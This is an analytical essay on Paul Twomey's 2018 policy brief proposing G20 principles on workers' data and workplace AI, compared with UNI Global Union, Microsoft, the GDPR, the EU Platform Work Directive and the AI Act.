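# Paul Twomey's 2018 proposal for a G20 framework on AI in the workplace

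## Who proposed the framework, and why to the G20

In 2018 Paul Twomey, an Australian who had once run the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, proposed that the G20 adopt common principles for artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The G20 is a forum of major economies whose declarations are political commitments, not binding law. Twomey made the proposal in *Building on the Hamburg Statement and The G20 Roadmap For Digitalization*, a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The brief sets out fourteen principles, seven on the data that employers collect about workers and job applicants and seven on the AI systems that employers use.

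### The author and the forum

Twomey's best-known post was at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN (2003) announced him that March as its president and chief executive, the first from outside the United States. He held the post until 30 June 2009, according to ICANN's *Paul Twomey, Senior President*, and then spent six months as Senior President helping his successor settle in. (The Global Solutions Initiative's *Paul Twomey* page lists him as chief executive until 2010, which seems to include the handover.) Earlier, he headed Australia's National Office for the Information Economy and was the first chair of the committee through which governments advise ICANN's board. At CIGI he is a Distinguished Fellow working on internet governance.

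The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers. Its leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, during the financial crisis, and Bruegel (2018), a Brussels think tank, calls the G20 an "informal but influential institution". Each year one member holds the presidency, steers the agenda and hosts the summit. Germany did so in 2017, Argentina in 2018 and Japan in 2019. Anyone with a proposal therefore has about a year to interest the country holding the presidency.

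Several groups outside government feed ideas into this cycle, including the Business 20, the Labour 20 and the Think 20 (T20), a network of think tanks. In *How can the G20 advance multilateralism?*, Treyer (2018) says the T20's job is to give the G20 workable proposals grounded in research. CIGI was already involved in the T20 by May 2015, when it co-hosted a T20 conference in Ottawa during Turkey's G20 presidency (*Prioritizing International Monetary and Financial Cooperation for the G20*).

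A T20 paper competes with many others for officials' attention. *G20 Governance of Digitalization*, a study on the University of Toronto's G20 site, reports that the T20 made 89 recommendations for the 2017 Hamburg summit, 20 of them on digitalisation. It also cites the researchers John Kirton and Brittaney Warren, who concluded that the G20 had performed poorly on the digital economy even though Hamburg gave the subject unprecedented attention.

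Twomey does not really argue for choosing the G20, and he never weighs it against the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that writes labour treaties which bind the states that ratify them. Treyer gives a reason that would fit, which is that the largest economies can start coordinating in the G20 before they take a matter to the UN. But 2018 was an awkward year to ask G20 governments for a new common framework. Treyer warned that this view of the G20 faced opposition from inside it. The German chancellor Angela Merkel had made a similar complaint that year, in a speech printed in the Global Solutions Initiative's *Global Solutions Journal* (2018), where she described the multilateral approach as "under pressure, even in crisis".

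### What the G20 had already promised

Twomey's case for the G20 rests on what its leaders had already said. In Hamburg in July 2017, they wrote that digitalisation could create "new and better jobs" while raising challenges over skills, social protection and job quality. They committed to monitor how new technologies affect labour markets and to promote decent work during the transition, and wrote that a "Roadmap for Digitalisation" would guide their future work.

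Digital economy ministers had agreed that Roadmap three months earlier, as an annex to the G20 (2017) declaration from Düsseldorf. Twomey draws on three of its eleven points. In Point 7, the ministers commit to helping people adapt to new occupations and acquire new skills. In Point 8, they call trust and security fundamental to the digital economy, because "without them, uptake of digital technologies may be limited", and schedule a discussion of privacy and security for Argentina's presidency, which set the timing of the brief.

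The third passage supports the proposal less than it first appears to. Twomey quotes ministers as saying they would further discuss "frameworks as enablers for… workforce digitalization", and he offers his principles as such a framework. The full phrase in the G20 text is "frameworks as enablers for the sharing economy, workforce digitalisation and financial inclusion", and it follows a reference to innovative business models. Elsewhere in the Roadmap, ministers present the same models as a means of narrowing gaps in wealth and income. They had in mind arrangements that would spread digital work, not limits on what employers may do with software. The Roadmap's eleven points do not mention AI, and most of its commitments are to share experience, encourage or discuss.

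The G20 had named trust, security, privacy and skills as concerns and had promised to keep discussing them, but it had not asked for rules on AI at work. Twomey connected the G20's passages on labour with those on privacy, arguing that AI in the workplace involved both.

Twomey presented the framework as a way to achieve a "smoother and more socially acceptable introduction" of AI and of Big Data, meaning the collection and analysis of very large datasets. He reasoned roughly that workers fear for their jobs and distrust systems they cannot inspect, and that this distrust slows adoption and lowers morale. If governments settled the rules early, firms would have more certainty and workers would be reassured. His cautionary example was Facebook, which had recently had a data scandal. He argued that governments had lagged behind companies with a commercial incentive to watch millions of people,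 and he wanted them to avoid the same lag with AI.

### One proposal in several versions

The proposal appeared at least four times in 2018. T20 Argentina published the policy brief under its task force on The Future of Work and Education for the Digital Age. CIGI issued a version with a shorter title, Twomey (2018), *Toward a G20 framework for artificial intelligence in the workplace*. The Kiel Institute for the World Economy, a German research institute, released Twomey (2018), *Building on the Hamburg Statement and the G20 Roadmap for Digitalization*, as its discussion paper 2018-63. In September the Global Solutions Initiative printed the text in its journal, in an issue launched for the T20 summit in Buenos Aires, and the text is also on its website. Dennis Snower was president of both the Kiel Institute and the Global Solutions Initiative at the time, so this publishing record shows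 one network circulating a paper and is poor evidence of separate endorsements.

The differences between the versions look cosmetic. The journal version keeps the wording of the T20 brief and corrects some of its spelling ("Principal of Proportionality" becomes "principle"). The abstract of the Kiel paper replaces "this Policy Brief" with "this paper" and otherwise barely differs from the brief. The research library Altiorem, in *Toward a G20 framework for artificial intelligence in the workplace*, summarises the CIGI version as offering principles and two paths to adoption, with human control that regulators can test, all of which is also in the T20 text.

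The brief has three parts: the principles, a page on the two paths by which the G20 might adopt them, and an appendix of reasons that takes up nearly half the document. The principles, with their headings shortened, are these:

| Data about workers | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Right to know what data employers collect | Human focus and human control |
| Accuracy and legal privacy | Shared benefits |
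| Proportionality | Fairness and inclusion |
| Anonymization | Reliability |
| Right to be informed about the use of data | Privacy and security |
| Limits on monitoring | Transparency |
| Accurate inputs, checked by "many eyes" | Accountability |

The right-hand column depends on a definition that Twomey gives in a footnote. He observes that nearly all software contains some algorithm and that most of it isn't disruptive, so he reserves the term AI for "automated decision-making informed by complex algorithms and machine learning capabilities". This definition usefully focuses on what a system does to people, so it covers a program that ranks job applicants but not a word processor.

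Twomey does not say how complex an algorithm must be to meet his definition, or whether it must use machine learning. A simple points formula, written by a manager, that automatically dismisses anyone below a threshold could harm a worker as much as a trained model, but on a strict reading the seven AI principles would not cover it. The definition also fits badly with the forecasts Twomey uses to show urgency, since those count jobs that might be automated by any means, including robots.

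### The job forecasts behind the urgency

The brief tells G20 leaders that new technologies "may affect up to nearly half of all jobs". The figure goes back to *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of computerisation. They asked which jobs machines could technically come to do. According to the summary of their criteria in KPMG's *Rise of the humans* (2018), the safest jobs need fine manual dexterity in cluttered surroundings, creativity or social intelligence.

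A job at risk in this sense will not necessarily be lost. Frey and Osborne describe two opposing effects of technology on employment. Machines replace some workers, but higher productivity draws firms into growing industries, where they hire others. The study measures only the first effect. Frey and Osborne add that the second has historically been larger, though they doubt that this is guaranteed to continue.

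Twomey reports the 47 percent figure correctly in his appendix, calls such forecasting "inherently difficult", and turns to the McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) for what he considers a middle position. In McKinsey's scenarios for 46 countries, automation displaces between almost none and a third of work activities by 2030, with a midpoint of 15 percent. Between 75 million and 375 million people, or 3 to 14 percent of the world's workforce, would need to change occupational category, a large disruption but one compatible with full employment.

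The footnote supporting "nearly half of all jobs" is much less careful. It cites KPMG for the claim that digital technologies could displace 130 million knowledge workers by 2025, and equates that number with 47 percent of all US jobs. The two figures cannot both be right, because the United States had roughly 150 million payroll jobs in 2018, and 47 percent of that is about 70 million.

The most likely explanation is that someone combined a worldwide number with an American percentage. Frey and Osborne cite a McKinsey estimate that algorithms might replace about 140 million knowledge workers worldwide. Similarly loose figures were circulating elsewhere. KPMG's *Employees an endangered species* (2016) equates "more than 100 million knowledge workers" with a third of the world's jobs, but then puts 240 million such workers at a little over 10 percent of the global workforce.

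Twomey copied the error and dropped some of the caution around it. KPMG attributes the numbers to "proponents" of the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution and adds that "the jury is still out" on whether digital labour will remove or create jobs. The brief says only that "KPMG reports" them. Another item on the list presents a risk as a certain loss. Twomey repeats KPMG's claim that the Bank of England estimates automation "will eliminate" 15 million British jobs, but KPMG's source is a newspaper article whose headline says that robots "threaten" them.

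The 2025 deadline has passed, but that date came from KPMG's list, while Frey and Osborne wrote of "the next decades". McKinsey's forecast runs to 2030. Employment figures alone could not prove the 47 percent estimate right or wrong, because employers can go on paying people for years to do jobs that could be automated, and hiring elsewhere can offset job losses in the total.

The brief covers job loss less than its opening suggests. Only one of its fourteen principles, the one on human focus, deals with jobs that disappear. The others are mostly about how employers and their software treat workers and job applicants, and the case for them would hold even if every forecast in the footnote were wrong.

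## Collecting and using data about workers

In the appendix to his brief, Twomey warns that software built around a narrow measure of output per hour may discriminate against slower, older employees whose experience the model leaves out. Suppose an insurance company logs how many claims each clerk closes per hour so that it can plan shifts, and a year later its managers use the log to rank the clerks for promotion. Every figure in the log is correct, but one of the oldest clerks ranks near the bottom because colleagues pass her the difficult claims. Twomey's seven data principles would give her several grounds for complaint, though the company would have a reply to most of them.

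The principles give employees, contractors and applicants for either kind of work the same right to know what data an employer collects. Former workers get less protection, because the half of the brief on data mentions them only in the principle on access and correction.

### From collection to correction

Under Twomey's proposal, workers and applicants must be able to learn what data an employer collects on them, why, and from what sources. Including sources is useful because it extends the right to data the employer buys or looks up elsewhere, such as an applicant's social media posts. But Twomey does not say when the employer must disclose this information or whether workers have to ask for it. The brief also does not explicitly require a second notice when the purpose changes, though on any fair reading, an insurer that told its clerks it was collecting data to plan shifts should notify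 them again before using it to rank them.

Under the principle of proportionality, the employer should collect no more data than the purpose needs. Planning shifts requires only hourly totals for a team, not a running score for each clerk, so the clerk could argue that the log was excessive from the start. But the company could easily have avoided this objection by mentioning "performance management" in its notice, because individual scores would then have been proportional to the stated purpose. Twomey also quotes advice to collect "only the right data for the right purposes and only the right purposes". Workers might use this advice to challenge the purpose itself, but he never says which purposes are right.

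Anonymisation would have helped the clerk most at this stage, because managers cannot rank people from a log without names. Under the proposal, employers should anonymise data "where possible" and keep identifying details only where they are important to the main purpose. Only the employee and the relevant manager should see those details, so the insurer could not show the ranking on a screen to the whole office. Removing names works less well in small teams, because in an office of three, anyone with the shift rota could work out who closed which claims.

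The principle on access and correction would let workers see their data and have it corrected, blocked or erased if it were inaccurate or breached their legal right to privacy. This would help a worker whose log wrongly counted an hour when the computers were down, but it would do little for one whose data was accurate and didn't breach that right. Workers should have access "and/or" some means of ensuring accuracy, so an employer might offer an internal audit without letting them see their data. Twomey is stricter about biometric data (such as fingerprints) and other identifying information, which employers must hold securely and process by "scientifically recognised methods".

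### Using the data

For a claims handler ranked by claims per hour, the best argument comes from the principle on career decisions. Under it, employers should tell employees and contractors when data from inside or outside the firm has played a part in such a decision, and workers should be able to appeal against both the data and the reasoning. She could therefore accept that the logged figures are accurate and still argue that claims per hour is a poor measure of someone who handles difficult claims. But Twomey sets no deadline for an appeal and does not say who hears it, so it might go to the manager who drew up the ranking. It is also unclear whether a ranking counts as a decision before the company has used it to promote anyone.

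Twomey's principle on monitoring is weaker than its heading, under which employers should limit monitoring to "specific positive purposes". He objects to continuous general monitoring only as the "primary intent" of workplace technology. He accepts monitoring as an "indirect consequence" of protecting production, health and safety, or of running an organisation efficiently. An insurer that logs its clerks' activity, for example, could say that it keeps the log to run the office efficiently and that watching the clerks is a side effect. Most employers could say the same of most monitoring, so the principle would prohibit little except surveillance that a firm admits is an end in itself.

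Finally, Twomey says "many eyes", including those of workers who know the job, should review the data that employers feed into AI. This review would probably have saved the clerk, since any colleague could have pointed out that difficult claims take longer. But the reviewers cannot stop the company, which could hear their objections and rank the clerks anyway. The company might also argue that sorting a log in a spreadsheet is not AI, but that argument is weaker because Twomey separately asks firms to review any algorithm they use to hire, fire or promote for bias and unintended consequences.

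The duty to report data breaches belongs with these principles, although Twomey puts it in his AI list, under privacy and security. He says employers or AI providers need to tell employees, customers and partners about a breach "as soon as possible". He does not say which is responsible when an outside supplier runs the software, or mention telling a regulator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is more specific. Article 33 requires the organisation in charge of the data to notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A separate article requires it to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high.

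### Why correct records can still mislead

Twomey thought public debate about AI paid too much attention to biased code and too little to bad data. His reasoning was the old programmers' rule of "garbage in, garbage out". A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, so flaws in the examples carry over into its decisions, which look objective because a computer made them.

Twomey's best example comes from outside the workplace. Some American local governments use software to help decide which reports of children at risk to investigate. Twomey thinks the best of these systems can be more comprehensive and objective than staff who screen cases under stress. But he quotes Erin Dalton, an official in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who said that all the data behind the algorithm was biased because the authorities watch black children too closely and white children too little. Dalton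 said that who gets investigated depends on who gets reported, not on who abuses.

Dalton's point supports the many-eyes principle better than it supports a right to correct errors. A record that a neighbour reported a family may be accurate, and correcting wrong entries would not change what the records measure. It takes someone who knows how reports come about to explain why they are a poor guide to abuse. Twomey argues that workers can often do this for an employer's data because they know the customers and the flow of work. Scrutiny also has limits, since the county had no unbiased records to use instead, even though Dalton could describe the bias precisely.

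*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a similar problem at work. In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work. The absences were real, but the system treated riders who were ill or on strike like those who had simply not turned up, and the court found the penalty unlawful.

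Twomey's other reason was "the Facebook crisis", by which he evidently meant the news in March 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. He says the affair exposed slow regulators and companies that collected more data than ordinary users could grasp, combined it with outside data to profile identifiable people, and held data on people with whom they had no contract. He considers these faults more serious when they affect someone's working life, and the right to know the purpose and sources of data addresses them fairly directly. His comparison leaves out that employees who refuse to be logged may lose their jobs, whereas Facebook users can close their accounts.

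### What Twomey took from a trade union list

UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions, had published ten principles on workers' data, the first of which is that consent should not be the legal basis for processing data at work. Twomey does not mention consent in his principles, although he borrowed a good deal from UNI's list.

The "one group" that Twomey quotes on collecting only the right data is UNI Global Union, in its *Top 10 Principles for Workers' Data Privacy and Protection*. He names the federation only in his references and in the appendix, for a sentence on human dignity. Other parts of his proposal also appear in UNI's list, including the right to have data "rectified, blocked or erased", the "scientifically recognised methods" for biometric data, and the duty to tell workers when an important decision is based on internal or external data. Some of this wording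 may be older, because UNI says it drew on the GDPR and on a 2015 Council of Europe recommendation about employment data.

Twomey adapted his passage on monitoring from one by UNI Global Union about equipment that reveals where workers are. UNI would let employers introduce such equipment only if it proved necessary, and said it "must not lead to continuous monitoring". Monitoring could be only an indirect consequence of something the firm needed to do, not the purpose. Twomey broadened the passage to cover every kind of workplace monitoring, but he dropped the test of necessity and replaced the ban on monitoring as the purpose with advice against it as the "primary" intent. Without these changes, the insurer could not defend itself so easily.

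Twomey also left out nearly everything that would have given workers power as a group. Under UNI Global Union's list, workers who suspect that monitoring threatens their privacy or dignity can call for a veto on it until the employer proves in writing that it doesn't and the workers approve. Shop stewards sit on a body that governs the firm's data, and a collective agreement puts all ten principles into force. Platform workers can take their ratings to another platform. The brief includes none of this, though it gives workers individual rights and a part in reviewing data. The texts' different audiences probably explain much of the gap. UNI wrote its principles "to slot into collective bargaining", according to its *10 Principles for Workers’ Data Rights and Privacy* (2017), while Twomey needed the agreement of twenty governments, some of them unfriendly to unions. His brief adds the principle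 on anonymisation and the review of data by many people.

### What European law requires

Much of what the brief proposes on worker data was already law in the EU when Twomey published it. The GDPR covers personal data in general, including data about workers, and its Chapter III, *Rights of the data subject*, fills several gaps in his text. An employer must tell people its purposes when it collects data from them. If it gets the data elsewhere, it must also name the source, normally within a month. People can request a free copy of their data, and the employer has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. It must correct errors without undue delay.

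The insurer would have had to tell its clerks about the ranking before reusing the log, because the GDPR requires companies to give notice before they use personal data for a new purpose. The clerk might also have a right to object, which is missing from the brief. If the company uses her data on the legal ground of its own "legitimate interests", she can object because of her particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue.

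Twomey's principles on notice and access would therefore have changed little for the G20's European members. They would have mattered more in countries without a law like the GDPR. The G7 Employment Working Group's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use* notes that Canada's privacy statute also provides for access and correction. It adds that Germany has announced a draft law on employees' data, which suggests that even a government with the GDPR sees a need for more detailed rules at work.

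The European Commission has proposed narrowing the right of access by letting organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. This could cause trouble for workers, who often want their file because they are in a dispute with their employer. Much of the point of access in Twomey's scheme is to help workers contest decisions. The German employers' confederation, the BDA, however, asks for a clearly defined right of access to prevent abuse in its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026). The changes are not yet law. Member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

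For people who work through apps, the EU has gone further than either Twomey or the GDPR. Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bans some uses of workers' data by automated systems, whatever the purpose. Platforms may not use these systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the person is not working or offering to work, or try to predict whether someone will join a union. An employer could get round a proportionality requirement by rewording its notice, but it cannot get round a ban that way. The ban does not cover output per hour, so a delivery platform can still log it. Simet and Bacciarelli write that the platform must explain how its automated systems judge performance and must consult workers' representatives before changing them. This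 consultation restores some of the collective role that Twomey left out.

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most governments are late with this one. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. France had said it would be late, so Italy was the only one of the three EU countries with their own G20 seats to finish on time. Late governments risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries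 met the deadline to implement law* that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

### How common the practice is

Ranking staff from logged data is no longer unusual. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It asked whether their firms used any of fifteen kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, including software that tracks work speed and software that keeps a performance leaderboard.

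The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 percent of managers in the United States worked at firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. These totals are high partly because the definition is broad, counting any firm whose software allocates work schedules or only collects data on workers without processing it. In Europe, 67 percent of firms used monitoring tools but only 35 percent used tools to evaluate workers. In Japan, the figures were 32 and 11 percent, while in the United States around 90 percent of firms used each kind. Regulation, such as the GDPR, is only one possible reason the OECD offers for the European gap, alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and their dealings with each other.

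Many of these tools contain no AI, so a law on AI would not cover them. Most of Twomey's data principles apply to an employer's data whatever software processes it, so they would cover tools with or without AI.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, reported by 28 percent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Decisions whose logic managers could not follow and poor protection of workers' health were each a concern for 27 percent. These are the views of managers, and the workers they manage with the software might well report more problems. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, calls the adoption rates "alarming" and the protections inadequate. But nearly 90 percent of managers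 said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines or audits, and almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. The OECD says more research is needed to find out how well these safeguards work.

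## Deploying AI that affects workers

Twomey drew his seven principles on AI systems largely from lists by Microsoft and UNI Global Union, a federation of unions. Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018) sets out six principles: fairness, reliability, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Twomey merges fairness with inclusiveness and keeps the other four as headings. His other two headings, on human focus and shared benefits, are closer to UNI's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a companion to its list on workers' data. He includes both works in his references and says he is building on the thinking of companies and unions, but he doesn't mark which sentences in the principles came from which source.

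The full UNI list, published in Spanish as UNI Global Union's *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, contains several of the brief's more specific demands, including a right to an explanation in recruitment, promotion and dismissal, a right to have a human review the decision, and access for accident investigators. The table takes UNI's English wording from the OECD's summary, *Ethical artificial intelligence* (2018).

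| Subject | Earlier wording | Twomey's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Microsoft: "respond safely to unanticipated situations" | "responds safely to unanticipated situations" |
| Accountability | Microsoft: "the people who design and deploy AI systems must be accountable" | "People and corporations who design and deploy AI systems must be accountable" |
| Legal status | UNI Global Union: "machines maintain the legal status of tools" | "AI must maintain the legal status of tools" |
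| Kinds of bias | UNI Global Union: "gender, race, sexual orientation, age" | "gender, race, sexual orientation, age, religion, income, family status" |

UNI names its sources, including a set of British principles for robotics, so some of this language may be even older. Twomey's small changes matter when an employer tries to apply the principles.

### Before the software goes into use

Suppose a company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys software to draw up shortlists. The software filters applicants by distance because its supplier believes that people who live near their workplace stay longer, and the company sets the limit at 10 km. Twomey describes a tool much like this in his appendix and warns that recording an applicant's distance from work may look sensible but discriminates against poorer people, who depend on cheap housing and public transport.

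Twomey's principle on human focus calls for a "human impact review" while the software is in development and a plan for managing disruption when an employer introduces it. The supplier would presumably do the review. But whether a distance limit shuts out poorer applicants depends on where they live, and a supplier with customers in fifty cities can't know that when it writes the software. The employer could find out, but its plan covers disruption to its own workforce, not effects on applicants. Twomey also does not say what the review should contain, who would see it, or whether a bad result would stop the product.

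The principle on reliability calls for "exhaustive testing", so that AI copes safely with situations nobody anticipated. Microsoft had asked for "rigorous" testing, which is more realistic, because testers can only try what they have thought of. Microsoft's book describes a system for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The system learned that patients with asthma died less often than others, which was true because doctors treated them faster and more thoroughly. If researchers had not noticed, the system might have recommended against admitting asthma patients. More testing against the same records would probably not have exposed the mistake, since the records contained the pattern.

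Twomey's best answer to this problem is to involve people who know the work, as his "many eyes" principle does for data. For AI systems, he asks only that workplaces follow "people-inclusive processes" when they consider how and when to use them, which an employer could do by simply briefing workers. UNI, by contrast, asks for consultation with workers on developing and using AI.

### Two meanings of fairness

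In a hypothetical pool of 200 applicants, 100 are better off and 100 are poorer. Because rents are lower further out, 80 of the better-off applicants live within the 10 km limit, but only 40 of the poorer ones do. The software therefore shortlists 120 people. Poorer applicants pass at half the rate of better-off ones and make up only a third of the shortlist. Yet the software treats everyone at the same distance alike. It would reject a rich applicant who lives 12 km away and accept a poor one who lives 8 km away.

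Twomey's fairness principle requires AI to make the same recommendations for everyone with "similar characteristics or qualifications". It also requires tests to ensure that workplace AI does not discriminate against the vulnerable. Software that counts distance as a characteristic meets the first requirement but still discriminates against vulnerable people.

Microsoft's original sentence is less likely to allow this result. It refers to people with similar "symptoms, financial circumstances or professional qualifications", which match its three examples of medical treatment, loans and employment. For a job, the comparison is between people with similar professional qualifications, so two equally qualified applicants at 8 km and 12 km should get the same answer. Twomey shortened the phrase, which allowed the comparison to use any characteristic the software measures.

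The company could satisfy both of Twomey's requirements by dropping the limit. If it wants to keep the limit, perhaps because staff who live nearby stay longer, it has to choose between the requirements. It could accept poorer applicants from up to 20 km away, which would put more of them on the shortlist, but then a rich and a poor applicant who both live 15 km away would be treated differently. Twomey does not say which requirement prevails, or how large a gap between groups counts as discrimination. He asks employers to check that bias does not "harmfully" influence the system, and the company might argue that a limit with a sound business purpose does no wrongful harm.

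Employers would have to run these checks regularly. Because Twomey adds income to UNI's list of biases, they would at least have to compare rich and poor applicants, which requires knowing which applicants are poor. Employers have no other reason to ask, and the data principles limit collection to what is needed, so they would have to declare bias testing as a separate purpose. European lawmakers have dealt with a related difficulty through a recent amendment that, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), extends the legal basis under the GDPR for processing data to detect certain kinds of bias.

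One company's checks would also miss the combined effect of many companies buying the same software. One employer's limit on commuting distance might rule an applicant out of one job, but the same limit at every employer could rule them out of most office jobs in the city. Twomey would have governments find and counter these combined effects. He drew on *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how linked welfare and policing systems reinforce one another against poor people.

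### What would a regulator test?

Twomey writes that human control of AI "should be mandatory and be testable by regulators". Neither Microsoft's principles nor UNI's include the requirement for regulators to test it. This could have been the strongest demand in the brief, but Twomey does not say what the test would be.

Twomey's supporting evidence is little help, because most of it concerns a different danger. He quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" and that it might redesign itself ever faster until it superseded humans. Twomey adds that hundreds of technical and scientific leaders have given similar warnings, but the news story he cites for Hawking's first remark is about a call to ban killer robots. A regulator worried about these dangers would ask whether people can switch a system off. A company can switch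 off its shortlisting software whenever it likes, but that doesn't protect job applicants if nobody reviews the people it rejects.

A useful test would therefore have to examine what the recruiters do. A regulator could slip in some excellent applications from just outside the limit and count how many the recruiters rescue. Having a person in charge is not enough if that person trusts the software too much or misreads it. Microsoft gives the example of loan officers who read a "70 percent risk of default" as a bad risk and refuse everyone with that score, although nearly a third of those applicants would have repaid.

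The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override results and stop the systems. A regulator could test for most of these abilities.

### Scrutiny without the source code

Twomey wants workers, customers and vendors to understand how AI systems reach decisions. Like UNI, he doubts that publishing the source code is enough. He also acknowledges that secrecy protects companies' intellectual property and sometimes their security, and he wants to encourage innovation. As "one possibility", he suggests algorithmic verifiability, under which a company keeps its code secret but discloses enough for outsiders to assess the algorithm's effects. In a footnote he says that a 2016 report by the Global Commission on Internet Governance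 explored the matter "in some degree".

This would work well on the shortlisting software. A tester could submit pairs of applications that were identical except for the address, and would soon find that applicants 9 km away passed and those 11 km away failed. With records of real applicants and their results, the tester could also measure the gap between rich and poor. The tester wouldn't need the code for either step. The method would be harder to use on software that combined hundreds of details about each applicant, because a tester who didn't know which combinations mattered could easily miss the harmful ones.

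Twomey does not say who the testers are, who pays them or what happens if a company fails. He is firmer in his appendix, where he argues that intellectual property may have to give way to the community's interest in preventing discrimination, and that companies may therefore have to disclose more about an algorithm's purpose, inputs and outputs. He also wants investigators to have access to the AI and its data after an accident. UNI proposed equipping every system with an "ethical black box" to record relevant data for this purpose. Twomey left that out, so an investigator might find that the system had kept no record of what it did.

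### Explanation, appeal and liability

The proposal's accountability principle gives workers, former workers and applicants a "right of explanation" when an employer uses AI in procedures such as recruitment, promotion or dismissal. Twomey noted in 2018 that the GDPR seemed to imply such a right, a point lawyers were then debating. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

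A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

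The judges ruled that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how much different data would have changed the result. Twomey asks for explanations that are "clear, complete and testable", but overlooks that a complete account of a complicated system is often unclear.

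The Court of Justice of the European Union also handled secrecy differently from Twomey. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law did. Algorithmic verifiability would keep the code from outside testers, whereas the ruling lets a public authority examine the secret material and so could expose a company whose explanation did not match its software.

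A job applicant living 12 km from the workplace might be told, in the kind of explanation the judges had in mind, that she would have made the shortlist had she lived within 10 km. This explanation is short and true, and it gives her something to contest. But she would not learn from it that poorer applicants pass at half the rate of others. Only a test across many applicants can show that, so she would also need algorithmic verifiability.

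The ruling concerned credit, but the GDPR's preamble also lists online recruitment without human intervention among the decisions covered. The right applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer might try to avoid it by having a recruiter approve each shortlist. Twomey's wording is broader because it covers any use of AI in these procedures. Article 86 of the AI Act also goes further than the GDPR by providing for explanations when an employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system.

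An applicant could appeal and have a human review the decision. The reviewer might only check her address, confirm that the software had applied the limit correctly and reject her again. Twomey's data principles let her challenge the reasoning as well as the data, but he never says that the reviewer must be able to override the rule.

Someone seeking compensation needs to know whom to pursue. Twomey insists that AI is legally a tool and that the people and companies who design and deploy it must answer for it. He cites Lorena Jaume-Palasí and Matthias Spielkamp, who argue that algorithms produce only statements of probability, which people then interpret and act on. They also point out that several people shape each result, which makes liability hard to divide. For example, if a supplier decides to filter by distance and the company using its system sets the limit at 10 km, Twomey would hold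 both accountable, but he doesn't say how they should share the cost.

Twomey does not choose a standard of liability. Microsoft prefers negligence, under which an injured person must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, so a supplier that followed normal industry practice might owe a job applicant nothing. Twomey borrowed Microsoft's sentence on accountability but not this preference, so governments adopting his principles could have chosen a stricter rule.

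### Workers whom the software replaces

The shortlisting software also does work that the company's six recruiters used to do. Suppose the company keeps two of them. Twomey calls for ongoing training in the workplace, which would help those two adapt but would not reach the four who have left. He relies on governments to plan "transition support" for those four as jobs disappear or change. The employer's plan for managing disruption ought to cover all six, but the brief does not require it to include notice, severance pay or another job.

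Twomey does not say whether transition support means retraining, income or help finding work, nor how much people should get, for how long, or who pays. UNI Global Union gives no amounts either, but it makes employers responsible for the jobs they cut, through retraining and chances to move to other work. It also wants workers in every form of employment to have access to social security. Twomey's proposal would leave governments with most of the cost of job losses while companies kept the savings, unless his principle on shared benefits changed that.

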